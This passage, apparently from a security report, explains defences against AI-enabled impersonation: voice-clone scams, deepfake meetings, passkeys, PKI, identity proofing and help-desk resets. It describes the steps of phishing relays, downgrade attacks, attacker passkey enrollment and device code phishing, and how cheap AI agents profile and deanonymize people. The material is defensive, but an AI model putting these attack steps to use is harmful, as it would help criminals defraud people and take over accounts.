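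There is even less evidence that people use the word under pressure. LaRubbio and colleagues point out that a person has to find the call suspicious before asking for it. The Californian mother who lost $5,400 hardly had a chance to ask. Arshad (2026) reports in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* that a man did the talking, ordered her not to speak and played only a short burst of what sounded like her daughter crying. She reached her daughter hours later, after the money was gone, and learned that her daughter had been at work all day.

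A family might therefore do better to add a rule that nobody sends money until the caller has given the word, however terrible the story. A supposed kidnapper's refusal to let the daughter answer is a warning sign, although a real kidnapper might refuse too. The National Cybersecurity Alliance, an American nonprofit, offers a simulated call in which an AI voice may cry or yell, so that people can practice. Nobody seems to have published a trial of whether this practice helps in a real call.

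### Questions about shared memories

People without a code word can ask something that only the right person would know. One grandmother in LaRubbio and colleagues' groups told a caller that she had three grandsons and asked which one he was, and he hung up. Her question worked against an unprepared scammer, but a prepared one could easily find her grandsons' names.

*Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) calls such shared secrets "relational passwords" and suggests, for example, that a parent ask a child for the name of their third-grade teacher. According to the paper, a fixed password that people write down is easier to remember but also easier to steal, while a question made up on the spot leaves nothing to steal but requires both people to remember the same thing.

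AI makes the ordinary questions weaker because it makes research on a stranger cheap. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, built an AI agent that starts from a few details, typically a name and an employer or university, and assembles a profile from public sources. Over 90% of the facts it reported were accurate, and a profile took less than 10 minutes and cost under $3. They give an example of how harmless details add up:

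1. Somebody posts a conference's acceptance email for a first paper, with the name hidden.
2. Another post praises the food near campus, and the site shows which city it came from.
3. The city has only one university, and the conference's public list of papers shows which author there fits.

Writing under a pseudonym offers limited protection. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), AI agents searched the web to match profiles without names to real people, at $1 to $4 per attempt. The system in *Social-HUMINT* (Casoria and Romano, 2026) profiled volunteers from their public posts and predicted, better than chance, which personalized approaches each would prefer. A scammer could use the same method to choose a story as well as to prepare answers.

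The accuracy figure in *Profiling for Pennies* covers only the facts the agent found, so we can't tell from it how often the agent would know the answer to a particular question. The agent also started from places like Google Scholar, and academics leave more traces than most grandparents. A question about a shared experience that neither person ever wrote about is still hard to research. But people may not know what they have given away. In AARP's *4 in 10 Older Americans Have Lost Money to Fraud* (2026), about half of American adults said they take quizzes or surveys or download free apps on social media, and AARP warns that quiz answers can match the answers to security questions.

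### Faces in a video meeting

Seeing someone live on video no longer proves that they are really there. NCSC's *Week 31* (2026), a bulletin from Switzerland's cybersecurity agency, warns that fake callers can hold conversations in real time using AI video made from existing images and recordings. Several fake participants can make each other more convincing, as in the Arup meeting, where an employee set aside his doubts because everyone looked and sounded like a colleague.

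A company can instead verify who joins its video meetings. If Halden Timber's owner calls one, the meeting app can send each participant to the company's login page. After a successful login, Halden's login server signs a short statement that names the account. The meeting service checks the signature and shows the name from the company directory rather than whatever the participant typed. Zoom, Microsoft Teams and Webex all let organizers admit only people who have signed in.

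With this method, the bookkeeper relies on the meeting company to report the login correctly. Certificates reduce that reliance. Each participant's device holds a private key and a certificate naming its owner. The device uses the key to sign the messages that set up the meeting's encryption, so the other participants' apps can check the signatures themselves. Most of the extra work is issuing the certificates to staff.

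Neither check depends on the face, but both fail if a criminal has taken over the owner's account or computer. They are also less useful between firms, because Halden's directory doesn't list the builder, who would probably join as a guest under an unchecked name. The bookkeeper could easily overlook a "guest" label beside a familiar face, so it is safer to keep guests out of any meeting about payments. A checked name also helps blind colleagues, whose screen readers can read it aloud.

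Software that detects faked faces requires no preparation by the other person. *Deepfakes, social engineering push identity checks into live conversations* by McConvey (2026) reports that the vendors Netarx, Onecom and Pindrop are adding continuous checks to calls. Barrington and colleagues note that forensic tools usually analyze recordings afterward, and that tools running during a call raise privacy problems. *DF-Captcha* (2022) proposed asking the caller to do something that deepfakes of the time handled badly, such as poking a cheek, folding an ear or dropping an object. Video generators have since improved a lot, and tests that rely on their weaknesses have to keep changing. Detection is a reasonable second layer of protection for meetings with strangers, but for colleagues with the same employer, the login is a better option.

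*WordSig* (2022) proposed that speakers on any video platform prove their identity by showing a stream of QR codes containing their digitally signed words. Viewers could then check that the holder of a known key had signed those words.

### Proof of being human

A personhood credential shows that a human holds it, without showing which one. An issuer first checks that an applicant is a real person who has not enrolled before, for instance by inspecting a passport or, as the World project does, scanning the person's eyes. The person's phone can then prove to a website that it holds a valid credential without revealing a name. The site can also receive a code that stays the same for that person, which lets it stop one person from opening many accounts. The code is different on every other site, so sites can't use it to link their records.

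The credential is designed to hide its holder's name, so it would not have helped the mother. The man who claimed to have kidnapped her daughter could have obtained one, and so could anyone who speaks through voice-cloning software. The credential might make fraud more expensive for a gang that runs thousands of fake profiles, because each profile would need a different person behind it. But people can lend or sell their credentials, or let an AI agent use them, so a gang could rent them, as criminals already rent verified advertising accounts.

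## Proving who is logging in

Many of the checks described so far depend on somebody's login. A criminal who can log in as Halden Timber's bookkeeper can join the company's video meetings under the bookkeeper's real name and send email that passes DMARC. Stolen or misused identities played a part in 83% of the compromises covered by Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* for the second half of 2025.

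Logging in should be an easy case for cryptography because the site already has an account record where it can store a public key. But most sites still rely on something the user types or taps, and a persuasive caller can talk people into doing either.

### How callers get past codes and approvals

Anyone who knows a password can use it, so many sites ask for further proof, such as a code sent by text, a code from an authenticator app or a tap on "approve" in an app. These methods work well against a thief who has bought a list of stolen passwords, but they do little against a relay attack, because the real site can't detect that someone else is entering the victim's code.

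An extortion gang called BlackFile built its business on such relays in early 2026. Google's threat researchers Larsen, McLellan and colleagues (2026), in *Welcome to BlackFile*, estimate that it targeted dozens of organizations in North America, Australia and Britain. An attack on Halden would go like this:

1. A hired caller rings the bookkeeper's personal cellphone, claims to be from the IT department and explains that all staff have to switch to passkeys.
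2. The caller directs the bookkeeper to a copy of Halden's login page, at an address such as haldentimber.enroll.example.
3. The bookkeeper types a username and password, and the gang immediately enters them on Halden's real login page.
4. The real page asks for a code or an approval. The bookkeeper thinks this is part of the setup, so they type the code into the fake page or tap "approve".
5. The gang, now inside the account, goes to the security settings and adds its own device as a login method so that it can come back without the bookkeeper.

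The gang didn't need a flaw in the login software or a cloned voice. In one case it used a script to download more than a million files. Its ransom demands typically started in the millions of dollars.

Criminals can rent the tools for this. Okta's *Phishing kits adapt to the script of callers* (2026) describes kits that let a caller choose which page the victim sees next. If the real site sends an approval request, the caller switches the fake page to a message announcing it, so the request looks normal. Okta has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells a login product that resists these attacks, but Google's account of BlackFile describes the same method.

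Some apps try to make approvals safer with number matching, which requires the user to enter a number shown on the login page. This helps when a request arrives unexpectedly, but a criminal on a call with the user can read out the number.

*Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, from the American standards agency NIST, describes passwords, one-time codes and app approvals as "not phishing-resistant". NIST no longer accepts approvals in which people only compare two codes and tap yes, because some users approved a request just to stop a flood of them. It allows up to ten minutes to complete a login with a texted code, but an attacker who relays the code to the real site needs only seconds. NIST also restricts texted codes, partly because a criminal may have moved the phone number to a new SIM card.

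Microsoft (2026) published a timeline of one intrusion from a similar wave of calls that began in May. The attacker passed the second login check one minute after the first attempt and was looking through the victim's list of work applications a minute later. Requests to the employer's document site and the victim's mailbox started at minute 11. Victims often open the link on a personal phone, so their employer's security software may record nothing, and the employee's memory of the call may be the only evidence of how the attack began.

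Callers also use workplace chat programs. Microsoft (2026) reports that by the end of June 2026, malicious calls on Teams had reached nearly ten times their mid-2025 level. That figure includes calls that go unanswered or end quickly, and their share is growing.

### How a passkey login works

A passkey replaces the password and the code with a key pair made for one site. The current standard is W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), whose third version the web's main standards body finished in August. Suppose the bookkeeper sets up a passkey for Halden's login page. Registration works like this:

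1. The bookkeeper logs in the old way and chooses to add a passkey.
2. The site sends the browser a random challenge, its domain name and an identifier for the account.
3. The browser confirms that the page really belongs to that domain and passes the request to the bookkeeper's phone.
4. The phone asks for a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN. It then creates a key pair and files the private key under haldentimber.example.
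5. The site receives the public key and stores it with the account.

At the next login, there is nothing to type:

1. The site sends a fresh random challenge, 32 bytes long in W3C's sample code.
2. The browser looks up which domain the page comes from, and the phone searches for a passkey filed under that domain.
3. The bookkeeper unlocks the phone to approve the login.
4. The phone signs a message that includes the challenge and the site's address.
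5. The site verifies the signature with the stored public key and checks that the challenge and the address are its own.

The relay fails because the signed message includes the address. In a toy version, the phone's public key is (33, 3) and its private key is 7, as in the earlier signature example. Halden's address has code 1 and the gang's fake address has code 2. The phone signs a two-digit number made up of the address code and a one-digit challenge.

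If Halden's site sends the challenge 4, the phone signs 14. The phone raises 14 to the power of 7 and divides by 33, and the remainder, 20, is the signature. The site raises 20 to the power of 3 and divides by 33. The remainder is 14, so the site accepts the login.

If the gang opens Halden's real login page, receives the challenge 4 and forwards it through the fake page, the bookkeeper's browser still reports the address it is actually connected to. The phone therefore signs 24, and the signature is 18. When the gang submits that signature, Halden's site recovers 24 from it instead of the expected 14 and refuses the login. The gang can't sign 14 itself without the private key.

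In practice, the attack fails before that. The phone has no passkey for the fake site's domain, so it signs nothing, and the browser won't let the fake page request Halden's passkey. If the caller persuades the bookkeeper to create a new passkey on the fake page, it works only there.

The browser is also much better than people at checking addresses. Criminals often put the company's name at the front, as in haldentimber.add-passkey.example, because people notice the familiar name. The browser checks the end of the address, which shows who owns the domain.

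A site can let its passkeys work at more than one address. A passkey for haldentimber.example also works on subdomains such as login.haldentimber.example, and the new standard lets one passkey cover at least five related domains, according to PPC Land (2026). This is useful for a firm with several national websites, but it gives the firm more addresses to protect. If Halden forgets about an old subdomain and a criminal takes it over, pages there could request a login signature. Halden's server can still reject the signature by checking the full address in the signed data, and it should accept only the addresses where staff log in.

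### What the site can be sure of

A successful login to Halden's site shows that a device holding the bookkeeper's private key signed the site's latest challenge, for a page at the site's own address, and that someone approved the signature on that device. The device can report whether it checked a fingerprint, face or PIN, but it never sends these to the site.

That conclusion depends on several assumptions:

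- The right person registered the passkey.
- Nobody else has a copy of the private key or can unlock the device.
- The browser and the device are working honestly, since the browser supplies the address.
- Halden still controls its own domain.
- The site actually performs all the checks.

The guarantee covers only the login itself. After that, the site usually gives the browser a session cookie, a piece of data that keeps the user logged in. Anyone who steals the cookie can use the account without a passkey until the session ends. BlackFile, for example, fetched documents by reusing cookies from its calls. A passkey makes that theft much harder because the gang never completes the login that would produce a cookie. But malware on the bookkeeper's computer could still copy the cookie from a legitimate login.

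A breach does less harm with passkeys than with passwords, because a thief who copies Halden's database gets only public keys, which can't log anyone in. Sites also can't use passkeys to track people from one site to another, because each site has a different key and can't detect the others.

### One device or several

A device-bound passkey never leaves the device that created it. That device can be a phone, a computer or a hardware security key (a small gadget that plugs into a USB port or communicates wirelessly over a few centimeters). A cloud account or password manager copies a synced passkey between all of a person's devices.

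| | Synced passkey | Device-bound passkey |
|---|---|---|
| If the owner loses the device | The owner signs in to the cloud account on a new one | The owner needs a spare key or has to recover the account |
| What a distant thief needs | Control of the cloud account, and often another secret such as a device passcode | Malware on the owner's device, since nobody can copy the key |
| Main cost | Reliance on the cloud provider | Buying, handing out and replacing keys |
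| Best suited to | Most customers and most employees | System administrators, people who release large payments, and likely targets of espionage |

Most people are much more likely to lose a phone than to have their cloud account attacked, so they should use synced passkeys. Someone whose account could give an attacker access to a whole company should use a hardware key and keep a spare in a safe place. Mandiant's *Guidance from the Frontlines* (2026), from Google's incident response team, also recommends hardware keys for staff with privileged roles.

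The American government's standard, published by NIST, makes a similar distinction. The current version (Choong, Regenscheid and colleagues, 2025) defines three levels of assurance. The middle level requires services to offer a phishing-resistant login, and the top level requires a key that can't leave the device. Corbado, which sells passkey software, points out that synced passkeys qualify for the middle level.

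Employers can enforce the choice by checking attestation, a signed statement about the type of device, which a device can include when it registers a passkey. Halden could accept only hardware keys for its payment staff. W3C gives the example of an employer that mails each worker a key with the passkey already on it and sends a temporary PIN separately, so a thief who steals the package can't use the key.

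### How many people use passkeys, and what changes

The best-known estimates of passkey use come from the FIDO Alliance, the industry group that develops and promotes passkeys. It estimates that 5 billion are in use (FIDO Alliance, 2026), up from 3 billion in October 2025, according to Mobile ID World's *FIDO Alliance Reports 3 Billion Passkeys in Use*. These are counts of passkeys, not people, and one person may have a dozen.

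For the FIDO Alliance's *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026), a polling company surveyed 11,000 consumers and 1,400 managers in ten countries in April. The managers all worked for organizations with at least 500 employees.

| Who | Finding | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers | Have turned on a passkey for at least some accounts | 75% |
| Consumers | Use passkeys whenever possible or most of the time | 49% |
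| Organizations | Have introduced passkeys for staff, or are introducing or testing them | 68% |
| Organizations | Staff mostly log in with a passkey | 30% |
| Organizations | Staff mostly log in with a password, alone or with a code or app approval | 57% |

The consumer figures probably overstate use in the general population because the company interviewed people online and included only those who regularly log in to websites or apps. People can also easily accept a passkey prompt without noticing, or mistake unlocking a banking app with a fingerprint for using a passkey. The report doesn't count the sites that accept passkeys, so it doesn't show how many of a person's online accounts they could cover.

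According to the FIDO Alliance's Passkey Index, which collects data from large online services, 93% of passkey logins succeed. Expert Insights' *Passkeys Are Twice As Successful As Other Authentication Methods, Says FIDO* (2025) reports that logins also took 73% less time and that services saw up to 81% fewer help-desk incidents about logging in. The participating services had already chosen to offer passkeys, and the 81% figure is the best result. The success rate may also be higher because sites often suggest a passkey only to users who already have one. Even so, a method that doesn't require people to remember and type a password should fail less often.

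There is much less evidence on account takeover, which matters more for security. Among organizations that had started introducing passkeys, 32% reported fewer phishing incidents, though this was a manager's impression rather than a comparison of incident counts before and after. A third of consumers said they had lost control of an account or received a breach notice in the past year, but the report doesn't compare passkey users with non-users.

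Google said in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since it began requiring hardware keys in early 2017. Google sells such keys, and its staff are not typical users, but the result is what we would expect from the keys' design when a company allows no other way to log in.

### Getting around a passkey

Most companies do allow other ways to log in. If Halden's login page accepts either a passkey or a password with a texted code, the gang's fake page only has to show "Passkey unavailable, please use your password". The bookkeeper then types the password and the code, and the relay works as before. This is called a downgrade attack. The 57% in the table matters more than the 68% because a passkey protects an account fully only when the site stops accepting weaker methods for it.

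Mandiant advises companies to remove texts, phone calls, app approvals and emails as login methods. That is feasible for an employer that can hand out spare keys, but harder for a shop with millions of customers, some of whom will lose their only device, so consumer sites tend to keep a fallback. Users can partly protect themselves by treating a missing passkey prompt as a warning. If a passkey worked on a laptop yesterday and the page asks for a password today, the safest response is to close the page and type the site's usual address. An attacker may also skip the login page and persuade the help desk to reset the account.

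#### Adding the attacker's own passkey

A criminal who gets into an account once through a weaker login method can register a passkey too. Bordjiba (2026), in *Vishing actors target Entra passkey enrollment*, describes a group that has been calling employees since April 2026 and leading them through a fake Microsoft passkey setup. The fake pages relay the password and code, then display instructions to write down a list of words as a "recovery key" and confirm the last one. These extra steps have no function in Microsoft's system, and Bordjiba thinks they are meant to keep the victim busy while the attacker registers a passkey on the real account.

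Microsoft emails the account's owner whenever someone adds a passkey, which would normally alert them to an attack. Here, the victim expects the email because they have just completed what looked like a setup. Bordjiba inferred from the kit's code that the attacker registers a passkey, and Okta, which published the analysis, had not directly seen a Microsoft account compromised this way. But the method is technically simple. Townsend (2026) reports in *New Phishing Toolkit Uses Passkeys to Maintain Access After Password Resets* that another kit, iAuthFlow V2, can register the attacker's passkey.

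The attacker's passkey keeps working after the victim changes the password and the company ends all open sessions. Cleaning up after a takeover therefore requires checking the account's login methods and deleting unfamiliar ones. A company can prevent most of this by requiring people to use an existing passkey or a company-managed computer when they add a login method.

A real setup looks different from the fake one. It opens a window from the phone's or computer's operating system and asks for a fingerprint, face or PIN. It doesn't ask anyone to write down a list of words.

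#### Approving a login on somebody else's device

Televisions and other devices without a convenient keyboard often show a short code at login, which the user enters on the service's website from a phone or computer. Criminals abuse this process in device code phishing. To get into a Microsoft account, for example, the attacker starts a login, gets a code and has the victim enter it on Microsoft's genuine page. Microsoft then gives the attacker's device access to the victim's account.

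A passkey doesn't help here because the victim is on the right site. The address check passes and the signature is valid, but the victim has authorized the attacker's device. Microsoft found that in the wave of calls since May, callers often used passkey setup as a pretext and device codes to gain access. The warning sign is a request to enter a code that came from someone else. Companies that don't need device code login can turn it off for most staff.

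Passkeys offer a safer way to log in across devices. The computer shows a QR code, the user scans it with a phone that holds the passkey, and the two devices use Bluetooth to confirm that they are near each other. A caller in another city can send a picture of the QR code, but the victim's phone won't find the caller's computer nearby.

#### The cloud account, the device and the people who share it

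The security of synced passkeys depends on the cloud account that copies them between devices. If the bookkeeper protects that account with a password and a texted code, a caller can relay those too. Cloud providers usually require something else, such as an old device's passcode, before they release the keys to a new device, but a determined caller can ask for that as well. People should put their strongest login on the cloud account and be wary of any message about a new device joining it. Of the organizations in the FIDO Alliance's survey that named technical or recovery barriers, 39% mentioned the risk that synced passkeys can leave the device.

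The guarantee assumes, among other things, that the user's device is free of malware. Malware may be unable to copy a private key from a hardware key or a phone's protected chip, but it can wait for the user to log in and then act inside the session. A malicious browser could also report a false address. The login would look normal to the user, so the first sign is often unexpected activity in the account. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises companies to consider the device's condition and location before granting access, and to watch for unusual logins and large data exports.

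Sharing a device weakens the link between a passkey and a person. If a couple know each other's phone passcode, either of them can log in as the other, and the site can't tell. Workplaces have the same problem with shared tills, hospital computers and factory terminals, and 39% of the same organizations named sharing as a barrier. Workers can each carry a hardware key with its own PIN, so nobody has to save a passkey on the shared machine. NIST accepts that families share phones for one-time codes and asks public services to let several people register the same phone.

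### When a fake bank calls

A passkey proves the user's identity to a site but doesn't help the user verify a caller. Suppose a stranger calls the bookkeeper at home, claims to be from the bank's fraud department and says that the bookkeeper's savings are at risk. The bookkeeper opens the bank's real app, logs in with a passkey and moves the money to a "safe account" that belongs to the criminal. This is authorized payment fraud, carried out through a genuine login.

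Passkeys may make calls like this more common, since criminals who can no longer steal logins have more reason to persuade the account holder to act. Okta says some banks and cryptocurrency exchanges are testing live caller checks like Monzo's. A passkey helps there by keeping a relay from capturing the customer's login to the app, but the customer still has to stop and check the app before sending the money.

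## Issuing, recovering and revoking credentials

A criminal who can't copy a passkey or forge a signature can still ask for a genuine credential. The request may go to a help desk that resets logins, an employer hiring remote staff or a company that issues certificates. If whoever handles it approves it by mistake, the criminal gets a working credential in someone else's name that passes every later check.

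This suggests that impersonators will move to these points as signing improves. The incident data support that only in part.

### How attackers got in

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers the break-ins that Google's incident response team investigated in 2025. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 breaches, using data from almost a hundred contributors. Both reports list how attackers first got in, when investigators could tell.

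| First way in | Mandiant | Verizon |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | 32% | 31% |
| Live deception, mostly by phone | 11% | 6% |
| Phishing (Mandiant's figure covers email only) | 6% | 16% |
| Stolen or misused logins | 9% | 13% |
| Malicious insiders | 6% | Not counted here |

Software flaws rank first on both lists. An attacker who exploits a flaw in a company's server often doesn't need to pose as anyone, so better authentication may not help.

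Neither list has a category for credentials that someone was tricked into issuing. Mandiant's 11% combines cases from one gang that asked help desks for password resets and another that persuaded employees to connect a malicious app to company data. Most of the insiders in Mandiant's data were North Korean IT workers. Even if every case in the 11% and every insider case involved a wrongly issued credential, the total would be 17%, about half the share for software flaws.

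The trend is unclear too. Mandiant's share for stolen logins fell from 16% to 9% in a year while phone deception rose. Criminals may be changing methods, but Mandiant also redrew its phishing categories for 2025. Verizon's 6% was the same as the year before, according to TechTarget, and Verizon added it to the chart because such calls had led to high-profile ransomware attacks.

Phone deception matters more where a login is the main barrier to attackers. According to Google Cloud, it accounts for 23% of cloud-related incidents, about twice its share in Mandiant's overall figures. A Mandiant executive told CyberScoop that such calls are powerful but take more time and skill, so we should expect attackers to use them mostly against organizations with a lot to lose.

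### A company that issues its own certificates

Suppose Halden Timber wants every employee and laptop to have a certificate. The servers, rules and people that issue, check and revoke those certificates make up its public key infrastructure, or PKI. A typical procedure looks like this:

1. Halden's IT manager creates a root key pair on a computer that never connects to a network. The private key stays inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs with a key without releasing it. Two people have to insert their own smart cards to use it.
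2. The root key signs a certificate for an issuing authority, the server that will hand out certificates from day to day. The root device then goes into a safe.
3. Halden installs the root certificate on all its computers, which from then on trust anything the issuing authority signs.
4. When the bookkeeper joins, their new laptop creates a key pair in its security chip. It sends the issuing authority the public key, with a signature to prove that it holds the private one.
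5. The issuing authority checks that the personnel records list the bookkeeper and that the laptop belongs to Halden. It signs one certificate for the bookkeeper and another for the laptop, each valid for a year.
6. When the bookkeeper connects to the office network, the server sends a fresh challenge. It then checks the signed answer, the chain of certificates, the expiry dates and whether Halden has revoked anything.

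The two levels limit the damage from a theft. If somebody steals the issuing authority's key, Halden can take the root out of the safe, revoke the issuing certificate and sign a new one. Staff will need new certificates, but their computers already trust the root. If somebody stole the root key, Halden would have to change the settings on every computer it owns.

Expiry dates limit how long a forgotten certificate keeps working. They also cause outages when nobody renews a certificate in time, so laptops should renew theirs automatically a few weeks early.

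When someone leaves, the issuing authority adds their certificate's serial number to a signed revocation list, but servers can keep accepting the certificate for more than a day. Suppose the bookkeeper resigns at 5 p.m. on Friday, IT revokes the certificate at once, and the authority publishes its next list at midnight. A server that downloaded the old list just before midnight, and keeps each list for 24 hours, will accept the certificate until almost midnight on Saturday, about 31 hours after the resignation. The delay is longer if the personnel office forgets to tell IT. Disabling the bookkeeper's account as well prevents most misuse in the meantime. Some companies instead issue certificates that last only a few hours and stop renewing them when someone leaves.

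Revoking the bookkeeper's credential shouldn't invalidate what they signed earlier. If they signed a contract in May, the builder needs to know that they did so before the revocation. A trusted timestamp, a third party's signed statement that the signed document existed at a certain time, can prove this.

The weakest part of issuing credentials is usually the rule about who may request what. *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of Mandiant's findings (Kutscher, 2026), reports that attackers have exploited badly configured certificate templates in Microsoft's PKI software to create administrator accounts. A template specifies who can request a type of certificate and what it will contain. If a template lets the requester fill in the name, an attacker who hijacks a junior employee's account can request a certificate for the chief administrator, and the certificate authority will sign it. Changing the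 administrator's password doesn't cancel that certificate. Defenders can check the authority's log for entries where the requester and the name on the certificate differ.

#### Running it or renting it

Halden can run this system itself or rent one from a cloud provider. If it rents, people who do this full time manage the root key, the hardware and the nightly list. Halden still decides who gets a certificate, so a hijacked administrator account can still order false ones. Running the system itself gives Halden full control and works without an internet connection, which can matter in a factory or a defense firm, but it requires at least two people who understand the system.

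Renting is the better choice for most companies that need a PKI, but many don't need one because a login server with passkeys already covers staff logins and meetings. Neither choice helps the builder check Halden's email, since the builder's computer doesn't trust Halden's private root. Halden has to buy certificates from a public authority for that.

### Checking a stranger's identity online

Halden's issuing authority relies on the personnel records, which are only as good as the check somebody made when the bookkeeper was hired. Banks have the same problem with new customers. Many organizations now make this check over the internet, a process known as remote identity proofing. It usually goes like this:

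1. The applicant photographs an identity document, and software examines its layout, printing and numbers.
2. If the document has a chip, the applicant's phone may read it. A passport chip holds the owner's details and photo, signed by the state that issued it.
3. The applicant films their own face, and the software compares it with the photo.
4. A liveness check looks for signs that the camera is seeing a mask, a screen or a generated video.

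Criminals can cheaply fake a photograph of an identity document. In 2024, reporters at 404 Media, a technology news site, passed the identity check at a cryptocurrency exchange with a fake ID image from a site that charged $15. Faking a face is harder but still possible. Hong Kong police described a gang that used eight lost identity cards to make 90 loan applications and open 54 bank accounts. They said the gang fooled face recognition with AI video at least 20 times.

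Some attackers hold a screen playing a fake video up to the camera. Others feed the video straight into the app in place of the camera's signal, so there is no screen edge or reflection for the software to detect. Defending against the second attack requires checking that the phone and app are genuine as well as examining the picture.

Reading the passport's chip is the biggest improvement available today. A forger can't produce the state's signature, so a fabricated passport fails. A criminal with a stolen passport still has to pass the face check.

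Stricter checks also turn away honest people. Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues tested five commercial services on 3,991 volunteers in 2024. One service that treated demographic groups about equally still rejected around 10% of genuine applicants, and another rejected Black people and people with darker skin more often. A bank that relies on such a service needs another way to verify people the service wrongly rejects, and criminals will try that route too.

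### Fake job applicants

An impostor who gets hired receives a genuine laptop, account and certificate from the employer. In July 2024 the security training company KnowBe4 hired a software engineer who turned out to be a North Korean using a stolen American identity and an AI-altered stock photo. The applicant passed four video interviews, and passed the background check because the identity belonged to a real person. KnowBe4's security team saw malware loading on the new laptop on its first evening in use and cut the laptop off within half an hour.

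The employer sends the laptop to an address in the right country, where an accomplice keeps it switched on so the worker can control it from abroad. Christina Chapman ran such a "laptop farm" at her home in Arizona. The scheme used 68 stolen identities, placed workers at 309 American companies and brought in more than $17 million. In 2025, a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

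Most of these workers take much longer to find than KnowBe4's. Mandiant reports a median of 122 days between the first sign of activity and discovery, compared with 14 days for all its investigations. We would expect this, because an impostor who does the job and logs in normally gives a security team little to notice.

Employers can find better clues that a new hire is an impostor outside the login system, such as a request to ship the laptop somewhere other than the home address, remote-control software on a new machine, or several employees sharing one delivery address. The strongest defense is to hand over the laptop in person, at an office or through a local agent who checks a passport against the face from the interviews. That may cost a day's travel per hire, which is small compared with a salary, but it gives up some of the convenience of hiring remotely.

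### Government identity wallets

A digital identity wallet is a phone app that holds signed versions of documents such as an identity card or driving license. With a wallet, a bank no longer has to judge whether a photograph of a document is genuine. European Union law requires every member state to offer one.

Lehmann describes how a basic wallet credential works:

1. The state issuer pairs each fact, such as the birth date, with a random number called a salt and takes a fingerprint of the pair.
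2. It signs the list of fingerprints together with a public key. The phone holds the matching private key.
3. To prove a birth date to a bank, the phone sends the signed list, the birth date and that date's salt. The bank sees only fingerprints for everything else.
4. The bank recomputes the fingerprint and checks the issuer's signature. It also sends a fresh number for the phone to sign, so a copied credential is useless without the phone's key.

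A span of 110 years contains only about 40,000 birth dates, so without the salt, anyone could take the fingerprint of every possible date and look for a match.

A generated face or a $15 document image won't pass this check. An attacker has to target the wallet itself, for example by enrolling a wallet in someone else's name, persuading the issuer to move a victim's wallet to a new phone, or talking the owner into approving a request. The EU's rules also provide for two people's wallets to authenticate each other, which could eventually help a mother check a caller who claims to be a police officer. Both people would need to have wallets and use them during the call.

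#### Where the EU wallet stands

EU member states are legally required to provide a digital identity wallet by December 24, 2026, and most will miss the deadline. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in September that only three of the 27 had delivered one. In December, a Latvian official said practically no country would be on time, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026).

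The two accounts may be counting different things. Estonia's information system authority, RIA, reports in *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)* that three states had applied for official approval by May, and it expected them to publish certified wallets by the end of the year. But the certification scheme is unfinished. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, wrote in early 2026 that nobody had yet deployed or certified a wallet and that it did not expect a security standard by the end of the year, according to Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets* (2026). ENISA put a draft certification scheme out for comment in April, Interoperable Europe reports, and the Latvian official said in December that the European Commission was still working on the requirements.

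Germany plans to offer its app, d-you, from January 2027, according to Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Klappt das mit der digitalen Brieftasche?* (2026). Latvia expects its wallet in the first half of the year. Banks, insurers, phone companies and large online platforms will have to accept wallets a year after the deadline, according to GDPRLocal's *EU Digital Identity Wallet*. Wallets are therefore unlikely to change how banks enroll most Europeans before 2028.

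#### Privacy objections and replies

Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) reports that digital rights groups fear the wallet will make Europeans easier to track. Tracking is possible partly because the phone shows the same issuer signature and public key each time. Two shops that compare records can therefore tell they served the same person, even if each asked only for proof of age.

Issuing a batch of credentials and using each one only once solves this, unless the issuer shares its records with the shops. A zero-knowledge proof would be stronger, because it would convince the shop that the phone holds a valid signature for someone over 18 without showing the signature. Cryptographers have known how to do this for decades, but it is hard to make it fast on a phone and compatible with the signature types that issuers already use.

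The other objection concerns what data companies will request. In *Digitale Identitätengesetz (DIdG)*, a statement to the German parliament, Lohninger and Zimmermann (2026) of the digital rights group epicenter.works point out that every company has to register and prove its identity before it can request wallet data. But each country can decide whether to check that the company needs the data it requests. Austria has made such checks for years. Lohninger and Zimmermann want Germany to do the same, especially because wallets will have to support health records such as vaccination certificates by March 2029.

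Supporters reply that the wallet is optional and that users choose what to share. Avondhu Press's *European digital identity wallets* lists a mandatory dashboard, where users can see past disclosures and report suspicious requests, and a public register of the organizations allowed to ask for data. These safeguards would help after someone has shared too much. A check on each type of request would happen before the user shares anything and would not depend on users reading a dashboard.

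The check would also help against impersonation. If every shop and website asks for a full identity record, people will get used to approving such requests, including those from a sham company that registered properly under its own name. The register proves who is asking, but somebody still has to judge whether the request makes sense.

### When someone is locked out

People lose phones, so every organization needs a way to let them back into their accounts. Clorox, the American cleaning products company, says an attacker got in this way in August 2023. Cognizant, an IT services company, ran Clorox's help desk.

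Clorox alleges that a caller asked for credentials and a help desk agent provided them with "no authentication questions asked", according to the complaint quoted in Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025). The Record reports that Clorox accuses the help desk of repeatedly ignoring its reset policy.

The attackers then reset the tokens for the second login step, changed the phone numbers that received login codes, switched off security tools and copied files, according to TechRadar's *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach*. Clorox paused manufacturing and processed orders by hand for weeks. It is claiming $380 million, including $49 million in direct cleanup costs. Cognizant called Clorox's security "inept" and said it had fulfilled its contract, which covered only a narrow set of help desk services,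 according to CPO Magazine.

Clorox required agents to verify callers through an internal system called MyID and notify the right people after each reset, according to Today's General Counsel's *Clorox Sues Cognizant After Hack Exposes Lapses in Identity Verification* (2025). If the complaint is accurate, these rules failed because an agent could skip them and still complete the reset. Training alone is unlikely to fix this, because help desks exist to help people. Verizon's full report, as quoted by Keepnet, acknowledges that teaching agents to be unhelpful to a manipulative caller isn't simple.

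#### A reset that doesn't depend on the call

A safer procedure takes the decision away from the person on the phone:

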